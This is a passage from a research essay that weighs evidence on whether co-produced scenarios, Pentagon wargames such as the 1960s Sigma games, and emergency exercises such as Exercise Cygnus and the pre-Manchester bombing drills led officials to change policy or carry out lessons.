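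People who help build scenarios may also avoid threats they have no answer for. Research on companies suggests that managers can reject scenarios containing such threats, and officials have the same reason to reject them. A drought plan can cover a bad year, but few officials will propose a scenario in which residents have to leave the district.

### Fairness, soundness and relevance

*From regional climate models to usable information* sets out three qualities, proposed by the political scientist David Cash and his colleagues, that researchers often start from when they study why governments use some science and ignore the rest. Information is credible if it meets accepted scientific standards, salient if it is relevant to what users need to decide, and legitimate if the people who produced it were fair and considered stakeholders' values and interests. For a farming district, an excellent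 forecast of average rainfall across West Africa is credible but hardly salient. A good local forecast from a seed company might be salient but not legitimate, because farmers suspect the company of wanting to sell them seed.

These qualities can conflict. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* notes that scientists often simplify a question to study it rigorously, and can end up answering one no manager is asking.

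*Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, Ricketts and McKenzie, 2016) compared cases around the world in which people had produced similar knowledge about ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water or protection from storms. It tested which quality of that knowledge best predicted its effect on policy. Many factors mattered, but legitimacy, and the ways of working that increased it, explained impact best. Posner's dissertation, *The impact of ecosystem services knowledge on decisions* (2015), describes legitimate knowledge as unbiased and representative of many viewpoints. Based on the result, the University of Vermont, where he did the work, advised environmental scholars who want to influence policy to consult widely while they do their research.

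The result supports organisers who believe in participation, but it calls for caution. Because the cases involved similar knowledge, the science may have been about equally sound in all of them. If so, its quality cannot explain why some cases did better than others, even if sound science is essential. Causation could also run the other way, since people who saw a plan adopted may remember the process as fairer than they would have if a minister had rejected it.

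Legitimacy also achieves less when someone stands to lose. Saarikoski and colleagues (2018), in *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge in practice*, found that knowledge about ecosystem services played only a small role where it challenged established interests and the existing distribution of nature's benefits. Elsewhere, open, participatory methods and an influential champion for the findings helped. Koutiala partly fits this pattern. One participant praised the fair facilitation and said, "We had the feeling that our opinions counted." A year later no policy had changed. Without a champion in government, a fair process may have had little chance of changing one.

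### The case against working together

In *The dark side of coproduction* (2019), Oliver, Kothari and Mays argue that health researchers and their funders have embraced joint work without considering its drawbacks. (Kathryn Oliver is not the Sandy Oliver who wrote the paper for Britain's aid ministry.) Some of the drawbacks are practical. Someone has to find dates that suit everyone, pay for travel and stop the loudest person from taking over, and universities rarely budget for this or train anyone to do it. In Oliver and her colleagues' experience, this work falls mostly on junior and temporary researchers, women and people of colour.

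Their more serious worry is about power. People with confidence and the right vocabulary can dominate a group that is supposed to be equal, and the promise of equality makes this harder to see. Partners may want research that justifies a decision they have already made, which resembles what *Understanding the use of ecosystem service knowledge in decision making* (McKenzie, Posner and Tillmann, 2014) calls strategic use. They may press researchers to soften a conclusion, or stop them from publishing it. The researchers then lose the independence that made their advice valuable, and others start to treat them as another lobby group. Officials also take risks, because useful cooperation may require them to admit mistakes or uncertainty to outsiders.

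Kathryn Oliver and colleagues recommend less joint work between researchers and policymakers when the findings are likely to be controversial, or when the policymakers are directly responsible for delivering the programme under study. They recommend more when everyone agrees on the policy and the question is how to carry it out, or when researchers cannot do the work without officials' cooperation.

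Risk scenarios often go against that advice. Suppose the engineer in charge of a city's flood barrier helps write the city's flood scenarios. She knows the barrier better than anyone else, and the city can hardly use the scenarios without her. She also has a reason to prefer scenarios in which the barrier holds. She may sincerely find its failure far-fetched, and the group is likely to defer to her. Her involvement makes the scenarios easier to use but less likely to include a barrier failure, the event the city most needs to consider.

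Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in the shadows*, reply that critics are blaming joint work for the failings of universities. Careers depend on journal articles and budgets leave out the time that cooperation takes, so overworked junior staff do the joint work badly. Recruiting patients for clinical trials also causes delays. Disagreement can be a healthy sign that different views are being heard, and researchers have interests of their own, so working without partners does not make them neutral. Williams and colleagues also report meeting researchers who use the critique as an excuse to leave patients out.

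They object most strongly to the definition of co-production. For them, it means that researchers share power with patients, service users and people on the margins of society, so a project between researchers and officials alone would not count. They accept that worries about independence are legitimate when researchers work with practitioners from other organisations. That is a large concession for scenario planning, because a planning official is much more like a hospital manager than a patient. They do not answer the flood barrier example.

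Williams and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the democratic case for participation does not depend on evidence of results. If farmers have a right to a say in research about their land, nobody has to show that including them improved the district plan. But an organiser who tells a funder that officials will act on scenarios they helped to write is making a factual claim, which needs evidence even if the officials had a right to take part.

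Neither side measured the costs it was arguing about. Gerlak and colleagues offer a rough guide. Of the articles they reviewed, 39 per cent described unequal power as an obstacle, and the same share reported too little money or too few staff. These figures come only from published accounts of finished projects, so they leave out partnerships that collapsed along the way.

Organisers can reduce the conflict of interest by dividing the work. The barrier's engineer could help choose the question and correct technical mistakes, while people with no responsibility for the barrier write the story in which it fails. She would probably feel less committed to a scenario she had only corrected, but the story would be more honest.

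## When senior officials play wargames

Unlike most people who write scenarios for a farming district, the players in a Pentagon wargame can sometimes change national policy. In September 1964, the president's national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the deputy secretary of defence played a wargame about a war in Vietnam that their government was considering. If taking part in an exercise changes decisions, the change should be easiest to see when the players make those decisions themselves.

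### Ten games about one war

The September game was one of the ten Sigma games about Southeast Asia that the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran between 1962 and 1967. In the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a public discussion with three historians of the Vietnam War, Jacob Ganz explains how the games worked. A blue team played the United States and South Vietnam. A red team played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, and some games had a third team for China. Each team read a scenario and sent messages saying what it would do. A control team of experts then judged the results, updated the scenario and asked for new moves. At the end, everyone met to discuss the outcome.

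The first game, in 1962, started with a crisis in Laos and spread to Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the red team's explanation that it wanted to win even if that took years, while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. The game's lesson was that American troops, once sent, "will be there for some time".

The game of 6 to 9 April 1964 tested whether bombing North Vietnam could save the South. The archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes three teams of about 15 players and two rounds of moves. Most players were officers from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, or civilians of similar rank. Blue stepped up the bombing, and North Vietnam responded by sending more troops south. By the end, Blue could either widen the war, at the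 risk of bringing in China, or start to back down and lose prestige.

The Joint Staff repeated the test in September with much more senior players, and again the bombing did not bring victory closer. *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009), a blog post that collects published accounts, quotes the historian H. R. McMaster as saying that by the end of the game the fighting had lasted five years and tied down 500,000 American troops. The United States had about that many troops in Vietnam by the end of 1967.

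People now admire the games mostly for forecasts that matched later events. In the September game, the officer playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965. President Johnson sent them on 8 March, about six months after the game was played. This is the least surprising of the forecasts, because many of the players were officials who were already planning how to escalate.

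The finding about bombing is more impressive, but a game cannot show whether bombing works. The April game used free adjudication, in which the control team decides what each move achieves using its own expertise rather than fixed rules. Bombing failed in the game because experts thought it would fail in Vietnam. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, points out that several red players had commissioned or heard a RAND study based on about 145 interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which found them highly motivated. The players' knowledge also influenced the control team. The agreement between the games therefore does not amount to ten separate confirmations, because some of the same people and research influenced more than one game. Schneider also warns that if the Joint Staff had run a game a hundred more times, it might have ended very differently.

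The games also left out the option that some of the players preferred. Mark Moyar, another of the historians, says that they mostly tested graduated pressure, in which limited bombing is meant to warn of worse to come. The Joint Chiefs wanted a heavy blow from the start. Moyar thinks the games should also have tested that option and an invasion of the North. The later games assumed that the loss of Vietnam would bring down its neighbours, so they never tested the main reason for fighting.

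### Players who believed the result and players who didn't

Schneider and Ganz write that the games strongly influenced many players. They give two examples, CIA director John McCone and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, who both recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. But General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and defence secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games as useless and biased. LeMay thought they gave air power too little weight, and McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotion and too little to calculations of damage.

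The CIA's own history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, makes the first half of this account less clear. Harold Ford, who wrote it, was a CIA analyst who had played in the April game. He found no record of how McCone reacted to that game. On 3 March, a month before the game, McCone had written that bombing the North "would not win the war in South Vietnam", but in late May, six weeks after it, he was arguing that air attacks might be conclusive. He went to only one session of the September game, and a former assistant recalled that he "hated all war games" and went because the other senior people would be there. By late 1964 he doubted that bombing would achieve much without ground troops, which may be the loss of confidence that Schneider and Ganz describe. But in April 1965 he was urging Johnson's advisers to bomb harder, so if the games changed his mind, the effect lasted a few months.

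Ball is a better example of a wargame's influence, though he may not have played in it. On 31 May 1964 he asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air strikes when "a recently played war game" had shown that they didn't work. Ford believes that the question went unanswered. Ford doesn't name Ball among the players of either 1964 game, and the April players ranked well below him, so Ball may only have read about the result. He was also easy to persuade, since he had helped to study the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany.

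Most players who doubted the bombing had doubted it before they played. The April game disturbed Ford and a colleague so much that they wrote to McCone attacking the "facile assumptions" they had heard there. But weeks earlier, Ford had served on a government study group that concluded bombing would not work. The game seems to have made him more willing to say so, which resembles the mild effect that MIT's players reported in the 1960s.

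General Earle Wheeler is the most awkward case for people who believe in role-play. According to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), he led the team playing North Vietnam in one of the 1964 games and made it clear that he would not give in if he were in Hanoi's place. That November, the Joint Chiefs, whom he by then chaired, recommended air strikes on North Vietnam. He may have been consistent, if he believed that Hanoi would resist gradual bombing but not heavy bombing. Even so, playing North Vietnam well did not lead him to oppose bombing it.

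LeMay reacted most strongly. He was one of the senior officers who came to discuss the April game on its last day, and Ford, in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, recalls him furiously charging that someone had rigged it. The charge is odd, because LeMay was one of the Joint Chiefs and their own staff had run the game. But the control team decided what the bombing achieved, so he could dismiss the result by rejecting the team's judgement. Players can do the same after any game without fixed rules.

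### Between the players and the president

President Johnson, whose decision mattered most, did not play. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president, although officials did bring them up in discussions at the State Department and the National Security Council. Kempster reports that Robert Johnson, the State Department official who had led the study group, thought the president had "probably" read the results, and that others had assured him his report had reached the highest levels. His account is second-hand and dates from 20 years later, and Ford, who was in the same group, thought that its report had no impact.

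A better-documented episode that November shows how advisers could keep such findings from the president. Ford chaired a panel of intelligence officers in a working group on Vietnam, and the panel judged that bombing would probably not work. When the president met his advisers on 19 November, the finding wasn't mentioned by Rusk, McNamara or the working group's chairman, William Bundy, a senior State Department official and McGeorge Bundy's brother. Two days later the group sent up its final report with no sign that the intelligence officers had dissented.

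According to McMaster, Johnson made decisions over lunch with a few advisers, and McNamara was the dominant voice among them. McNamara is not on the lists of players in the 1964 games. McGeorge Bundy, who was also at those lunches, did play, but McMaster says Bundy found the result too harsh. So the games may have convinced many people in Washington without convincing either of the two who could most easily have told the president. Green, a deputy assistant secretary of state who Schneider believes played in 1964, was not at the lunches, but he correctly wrote in February 1965 that North Vietnam was unlikely to give in out of fear of more bombing.

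Telling President Johnson might not have helped, though. On 30 December 1964 he cabled his ambassador in Saigon, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." He already accepted the games' main finding, and he took it as a reason to send more ground troops. Moyar argues that Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought that leaving would cost him most of East Asia. Robert Johnson likewise told Kempster that officials at the time felt they had no alternative. His own group could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. The games had the same weakness, because they showed that a plan would fail but did not offer a better one.

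Schneider's main hypothesis for why the games were run, if nobody meant to use them, is that they kept the Joint Chiefs occupied. She cites McMaster's book on the war, in which William Bundy later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the election. Bundy was describing the planning in general, and Schneider applies his remark to the games. Her explanation is plausible, and it means that senior officials' presence at a game is poor evidence that anyone intends to act on it.

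By 1965 the games also came too late to inform the president's decision to send troops. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* covers a game that ran from 26 to 30 July, in which nobody ranked above major general or the civilian equivalent. The president had already held his main meetings about sending troops, on 21 and 22 July, and he announced his decision on the 28th, while the teams were still playing. The staff had planned a briefing of a few hours for senior officials, but it shrank to 30 minutes, and the director complained about this for three paragraphs of his report.

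In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty draws on his years as a Pentagon strategist and wargamer to argue that the days just after a game matter most, because the energy it creates fades quickly. Those are also the days when the organisers most want a rest. He would shorten games too, since the best players can hardly spare a full day. This is good advice, but it assumes that the decision has not yet been made.

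### Who controls the result

Suspicions like LeMay's have some basis. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a Hoover explainer, says that games are so persuasive that organisations have changed the rules to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. It also says that senior decision makers often rely on lessons from games they have played in, but it gives no examples, and the Sigma players are mostly evidence against this claim.

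*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the conclusions of 17 experienced wargamers about such abuse. They think deception can enter at every stage, from the first talk with the sponsor (whoever commissions the game) to the final report, and that the people responsible often believe they are right. They borrow three warning signs from a study of scientific fraud, in which the cheats thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an experiment to come out the same way twice. All three are common in military gaming.

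The group's main recommendations are that Blue must be able to lose, and that sponsors and others with a stake in the outcome should play Red, not play Blue or judge the moves. An independent board should also review everything from the assumptions to the analysis. These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody has tested whether games that follow them change more decisions. Some of the advice is also hard to follow, because the group wants the game to fit the sponsor's preconceptions as closely as possible, so that he does not reject it, without letting those preconceptions drive the design. For example, a Sigma game designed to fit LeMay's preconceptions would have shown bombing to be much more effective.

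The best-known dispute over limits on the opposing side in a wargame concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise in which the US Joint Forces Command tested new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to prevent the Americans from intercepting them, then attacked with cruise missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation. The controllers restored the fleet. Van Riper said they later told his side to expose its air defences and leave some American aircraft alone. He gave up his command and called the exercise scripted.

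The organisers denied having rigged the exercise. They said that it combined simulation with thousands of real troops, who were available for only a short time and had landings to practise, and that it made no sense to let it end in the first few days. That is a good reason to refloat a fleet, as most training exercises would, but it doesn't justify saying afterwards that the new methods had passed a test. The command was developing the methods it was testing, and once its controllers limited what the opponent could do, a win for Blue was weak evidence of how the methods would work against an enemy free to act as he liked. The most useful result of the exercise was probably the sinking, which happened before the controllers stepped in.

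### Did a game change nuclear planning?

Supporters of wargames can cite Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon game of June 1983, as a counterexample to Sigma. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, claimed in a 2012 book that it changed American nuclear planning. In his account, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, John Vessey, took part in secret, and the players used real American war plans. The game ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people. Bracken says the shock led officials to drop ideas they had been taking seriously, including limited nuclear strikes to bring a war under control.

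If this is true, the outcome differed from Sigma's because Weinberger had authority over the plans and saw for himself where they led. He did not depend on advisers to tell him the result, and they could not keep it from him.

There is little independent evidence that the game changed war plans. The Pentagon has released a heavily censored report on it, which helps to establish that it took place, but a report written when a game ends cannot show what planners did in the following years. Showing that would require war plans from before and after June 1983 and some record of why they changed, which are among the documents governments guard most closely. Other influences also favored such a change. President Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States also did not give up limited strikes for good, since in 2018 the Pentagon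 asked for a new low-yield warhead for its submarines. Proud Prophet may well have frightened Weinberger, but the claim that it changed the plans still depends largely on one author and should not count as an established success.

### Games about Taiwan

Recent games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan are much easier to follow, because research institutes have played many of them in public. Two Washington institutes, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security, have run well-known games with former officials and four-star generals. In Schneider and Ganz's summary of the findings, such a war would be costly, bloody and hard to control, and would use up American stocks of munitions.

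They judged that by September 2024 the United States had neither increased its munitions stocks nor changed its deliberately vague commitment to defend Taiwan, and that Taiwan had not significantly changed its own defence plans. Newspapers and television had reported the findings, so nobody could have kept them from the White House as McNamara may have kept the Sigma findings from Johnson. That weakens the idea that the Sigma games failed mainly because the president never heard about them. Schneider and Ganz put more blame on the Defense Department's entrenched incentives. Munitions take years to make, though, so an outsider could easily miss a real effect by looking at stocks too soon.

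In April 2023 members of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China played a wargame about an invasion of Taiwan. The next month the committee adopted ten recommendations on Taiwan, several of them about getting weapons to the island sooner. Recommendations are only stated intentions until Congress passes and funds them. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, wanted Congress to use wargames routinely in writing budgets and laws. He chose the subject of the game, and he had been calling for more arms for Taiwan long before he played. The game may have helped him persuade colleagues, but he would very likely have recommended much the same without it.

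The committee could have run a fairer test by asking every member beforehand, in confidence, how much to spend on munitions. Afterward, it could have asked the same question of those who had played and of colleagues who had only read the institute's report.

### Why famous games cannot give a success rate

Counting Sigma as a failure, Proud Prophet as a possible success, Millennium Challenge as a scandal and the Taiwan games as undecided would not show how often wargames influence senior officials, because these games are not a random sample. The Joint War Games Agency wrote in its 1965 report that it usually ran exercises for senior or cabinet-level officials three or four times a year. At that pace it would have held 30 or 40 in a decade, and hardly any of them are famous.

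Wargames that change decisions make better stories, so they are more likely to become famous, which can make games look more effective than they are. As an invented example, suppose that 4 out of 40 games changed a decision, and that writers described half of those but only 1 in 20 of the rest. A reader would find about two successes (4 × 0.5) and two failures (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), and would conclude that games work about half the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

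The distortion can also run the other way. Historians remember Sigma because it was right and officials ignored it. They would have little interest in a game that wrongly predicted disaster and that officials sensibly ignored, or in one that led a general to drop a bad idea before anyone else had heard of it. Yet getting a general to drop a bad idea that early may be the most valuable thing a game can do.

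Secrecy also limits the evidence. Even for Sigma, the Hoover Institution holds original documents for only six of the ten games, and its staff have not been able to find records of the one planned for 31 October 1963. Outsiders cannot check an official's claim that a classified game changed their mind. To estimate how often games are followed by changes in plans and budgets, an investigator would need a complete list of one agency's games over several years, drawn up before anyone knew which had mattered, and would then have to look for those changes after each game. The agency's files may contain such a list for the 1960s.

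## Whether the lessons of emergency exercises are carried out

It is easier to trace what happened after an emergency exercise than after a secret wargame. Planners hold these exercises often and are instructed in their guidance to write down what went wrong, and after a disaster an auditor or a public inquiry sometimes checks what they did about it. Acting on the findings also usually requires less than it did after the Sigma games, when a president would have had to give up a war. Usually someone has to order equipment, settle who is in charge or write a plan for care homes.

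### Where a finding gets lost

Suppose the hospital group's exercise shows that night staff cannot find the paper drug charts. Before this can help a patient, someone must record it in the after-action report, a named manager must take responsibility for it, the group must pay for new charts and somewhere to keep them, and the charts must reach the wards. Someone should then visit a ward at night and ask a nurse to find one. This check is the easiest step to skip, because once someone marks the item "complete" on a spreadsheet, nobody has a reason to do it.

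Findings from some exercises are never written down, or the reports are lost. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. For *Biodefense* (2021), GAO could get after-action reports or similar documents on only 42 of them. For the rest, agencies said they had never written a report, could not find one or had no authority to release it.

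Other findings are never assigned to anyone. In February 2016 British health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and drew up a list of 12 actions. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the Department of Health had commissioned the exercise but never made anyone responsible for the actions. Those it failed to complete included a briefing paper on South Korea and a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. One official can write a briefing paper in a few days, so lack of money can hardly have been the obstacle. In September 2020 the department conceded that understanding the Asian response better might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

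### What happened to the lessons of Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved administrations, the health service, six prisons and eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships. The scenario opened in the seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths, and officials held four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The organisers listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

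The Inquiry traced what the government did next.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Prime Minister Theresa May tells a cabinet sub-committee that pandemic influenza is the country's greatest risk. Nobody there mentions the main conclusion of Cygnus, and the sub-committee never meets again |
| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons |
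| April 2017 | The board's work plan leaves out three things the sub-committee had asked for, including work on more radical ways to control transmission |
| August 2017 | The official in charge of civil emergencies warns that the health department has not committed enough staff and money |
| April 2018 | Two ministers report that "a lot has been achieved" and move the deadline from early 2018 to early 2019 |
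| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, as covid is spreading |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons are still incomplete |

More than three and a half years after the exercise, and several months into a real pandemic, the government had completed eight of the 22 lessons. It had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the planning for excess deaths, but it had not finished planning for extra capacity in social care, a weakness that exercises had repeatedly exposed. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 when covid arrived.

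Several officials blamed the delays on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. It did take staff away from their work, but the board had already missed its first deadline by April 2018, and no-deal planning grew most in the second half of that year. The Inquiry concluded that the work would have been late anyway. Ministers replied that Yellowhammer had also helped, because it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff and larger stocks of critical medicines. Both may be true, but extra staff, though useful in a pandemic, could not make up for the unfinished plan for care homes.

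It's harder to say how much harm came from not carrying out the lessons. The Inquiry believes the country would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises, and for social care that is very likely right. But Cygnus began in week seven, so nobody practised stopping the virus, and no British exercise before covid had rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. Even if the government had carried out all 22 Cygnus lessons, it would still have had to invent its testing system in 2020. Carrying out the neglected actions from Alice, a much smaller exercise, would probably have helped more.

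### The same complaints for ten years

GAO closely read 19 after-action reports, 11 from American exercises and eight from real outbreaks, to see whether the same problems kept recurring. It found 155 shortcomings that involved more than one department, including 54 in coordinating the response and 52 in sharing information. Both kinds of problem occurred throughout the decade and again in 2020. Officials from all four departments that GAO audited said agencies were not required to fix problems they shared. Each agency head is responsible for that agency, so a problem between two agencies can easily be left with no one responsible for it.

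GAO's evidence of neglect is weaker than the Cygnus list, because GAO did not check whether agencies had acted on each finding and its categories are broad. A complaint about anthrax in 2010 and another about influenza in 2019 can both come under "manage information" even if officials fully dealt with the first. Homeland Security officials told GAO that preparedness had steadily improved, because each exercise tends to address a gap that the previous one exposed. They could cite the main federal plan for biological incidents, which planners revised in 2017 using lessons from real epidemics and from exercises on anthrax and SARS. That revision counts as uptake, though improving a plan does not by itself stock supplies such as masks.

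The best-known American case is also less damning than it looks. In August 2019 federal and state officials took part in Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic starting in China. They could not agree on who was leading parts of the response, and the health department's after-action report warned that supplies of protective equipment and ventilators might not meet demand. Covid reached the United States five months later, and the health department told GAO that it had not had time to act. Five months is too short to rebuild a supply chain. It is harder to excuse the similar shortage of surge capacity that a Defense Department exercise found in 2015, since there was more time to fix it.

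GAO made 16 recommendations, four to each department. One of the four was to review exercise results regularly, look for the causes of recurring problems and name the agencies responsible for fixing them. Three departments agreed with all four, and the Defense Department partly agreed. Two interagency bodies were to do the work. In 2022 a new national strategy abolished both and gave the lead to the White House, without transferring their duties to anyone. GAO then closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid". Within about a year, nobody was responsible for carrying them out, though the White House may be doing some of this work.

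### Health departments that helped to design their exercises

Federal officials and British civil servants mostly played through scenarios that exercise staff had prepared. If helping to build a scenario makes people act on it, local organisations that shared in the design might carry out more of the lessons. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes 31 tabletop exercises that researchers at RAND and their partners ran with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006. Representatives of the departments worked on the scenarios, partly because small errors, such as an outdated hospital name, can make players stop believing in the story. In the influenza exercises, local people first chose the issues, and the designers then wrote the scenario around those issues.

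Players discussed an outbreak of a disease such as smallpox, plague or botulism for two to eight hours, then reviewed what had gone well and badly. Nearly all the departments were unsure when to hand control to the state, and their plans for extra hospital capacity failed under mild questioning. One participant said that they had pop-up tents and beds but no one to staff them.

Dausey and colleagues noticed that departments fairly consistently identified gaps they already knew about from earlier exercises or real events but had not fixed. The reasons included lack of time and not knowing how to make the change. This doesn't show that joint design fails, because the researchers never visited the same department twice, and the earlier exercises may have used ready-made scenarios. But the reasons suggest that commitment may not be enough. A health officer who feels that a scenario is partly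 hers may want to fix the gap more, but she has no more time to do it and still may not know how to recruit volunteer nurses.

In response, the researchers changed the end of the exercise so that participants had to rank the problems and draft an action plan for no more than three of them. That is sensible, since three items are more likely to get done than 22, but the researchers did not check whether anyone had carried out the plans.

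They thought that departments in the later exercises performed better than those in the earlier ones. But these were different departments, so the difference could reflect which ones took part. The federal government had also been funding health departments' preparations since 2001, so any real improvement could have come from that money rather than from practice.

### Do hospitals that practise more do better?

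*Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) compared hospitals during a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher on objective measures than those that had done fewer. Size, teaching status, years of experience with preparedness and the number of recent training courses made no difference.

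That last result is the most interesting, because a hospital that simply cared more about emergencies would presumably also send its staff on more courses, and the courses did not predict the score. Still, the researchers measured the hospitals only once, so they cannot rule out that well-run hospitals both exercise more and score higher. They also measured performance in another exercise. People who have done three tabletops know what answers a facilitator wants, so some of the advantage may be skill at tabletops.

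Most evaluations stop even earlier, when participants go home. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises*, explain that outside observers often score how the organisation did on the day, while studies of what individuals learned rely on participants' own ratings, mostly from questionnaires that had not been shown to be reliable. Self-ratings can inflate confidence, though in one study players judged themselves more harshly than the evaluators did. Reports written afterwards do not help much either. Van Haperen (2001), in *Value of Simulation Exercises for Emergency Management in the United Kingdom*, analysed the reports from British tabletop exercises for signs of learning and could draw no obvious conclusions.

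### The night of the Manchester bombing

Defenders of exercises can reply that identifying problems to fix is only part of the benefit. Participants also meet each other and practise, which should help even if nobody acts on the after-action report. Testing this requires a real emergency soon after an exercise, which is rare.

In March 2017, health staff in Manchester tried out a new plan in two exercises. The plan set in advance how many of the injured each hospital would take after an attack. In Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, 108 staff, mainly commanders, talked through an attack with about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff handled 187 simulated casualties of a bombing and shooting in real time. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment.

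Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to the 2017 attacks, all but seven of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. One recalled seeing people from the Socrates exercise at the hospital: "we looked at each other and went, okay, we've done this". Managers used the new casualty plan that night, though it was unfinished, because Socrates had convinced them that it worked. Ambulance controllers did not have to ring round to ask who had room. One interviewee kept operating theatre space for head injuries and said this saved lives. Staff had also used the two months since the exercises to fix simple problems, which one interviewee said left them free to concentrate on getting blood to patients.

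These accounts are specific and believable, but the survey is much weaker evidence. The 36 people who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better trained than the 50 who had not, scoring 3.61 against 3.06. On the other 17 measures, including how well they and their organisations had performed, the two groups gave about the same answers. The researchers call their results "strong objective evidence", which is too generous a description of data that consist entirely of volunteers' self-reports. The survey could also understate the benefit, because people who had missed the exercises worked that night beside colleagues who had taken part.

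The survey results are discouraging for tabletop exercises in particular. Of the 28 people who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the discussion exercise, said the same about it, and three of those five had also attended Socrates.

The benefit may also fade quickly. One interviewee panicked for a couple of minutes, found her action card and then "worked like clockwork", but she was not sure she would have done so six months after the exercise. Contacts disappear as people change jobs. If a fifth of staff leave their posts each year, an invented but ordinary rate, two people who met at an exercise have a 93 per cent chance of both still being in post two months later. By the time covid arrived, three and a quarter years after Cygnus, that chance would have been 23 per cent, so most of the working relationships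 formed at Cygnus would have gone.

In May 2016, a year before the bombing, the police simulated an attack on a shopping centre in Exercise Winchester Accord. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, the public inquiry into the bombing heard that the exercise had overwhelmed the Force Duty Officer, the inspector who first takes charge. On the night of the bombing, the Force Duty Officer was struggling with his different roles within 26 minutes, and others had difficulty reaching him by phone, though he denied that he had been overwhelmed. Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on him. A timeline from Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service shows that the emergency services got a dedicated line to the Force Duty Officer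 in June 2017, within weeks of the bombing.

In one city on the same night, recent practice seems to have helped the hospitals, while the police repeated a failure from their earlier exercises. The difference was due partly to timing and partly to the kind of remedy involved. A surgeon who learns to keep a theatre free can do it the next time on his own authority, but an inspector who finds that he has too many jobs cannot hand some of them to other people until his superiors redesign the role.

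### Why persuaded officials change so little

Leaders were convinced of the risk of pandemic influenza, but the work that followed Cygnus fell short. The prime minister herself had called it the greatest risk, yet the board never planned all the work the sub-committee had asked for. Similarly, staff in the American cities that tested letters remembered which messages had worked, but organisational inertia kept most of the new ones from being sent.

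One reason is that delay nearly always looks reasonable at the time. Only the no-deal exit had a date, so preparing for a pandemic could seem less urgent. Suppose that a severe pandemic has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any year. Putting off the care home plan for one year to meet a fixed deadline is then a reasonable risk. But if officials make the same choice every year for ten years, the chance that a pandemic arrives in that time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Roger Hargreaves, a senior crisis official, told the Inquiry of at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had made the Cabinet Office reorder its priorities. That is more than two a year, so a plan that has to wait for a quiet period is unlikely to be finished.

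Setting up a body to deal with a problem can also make people stop worrying about it. Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, nearly two years after Cygnus. Officials told him about the exercise and the readiness board, and he found this "reassuring" because he believed that a body with resources was dealing with everything. Four months later the board stopped meeting for a year. A list showing which of the 22 lessons had been carried out would have been less reassuring.

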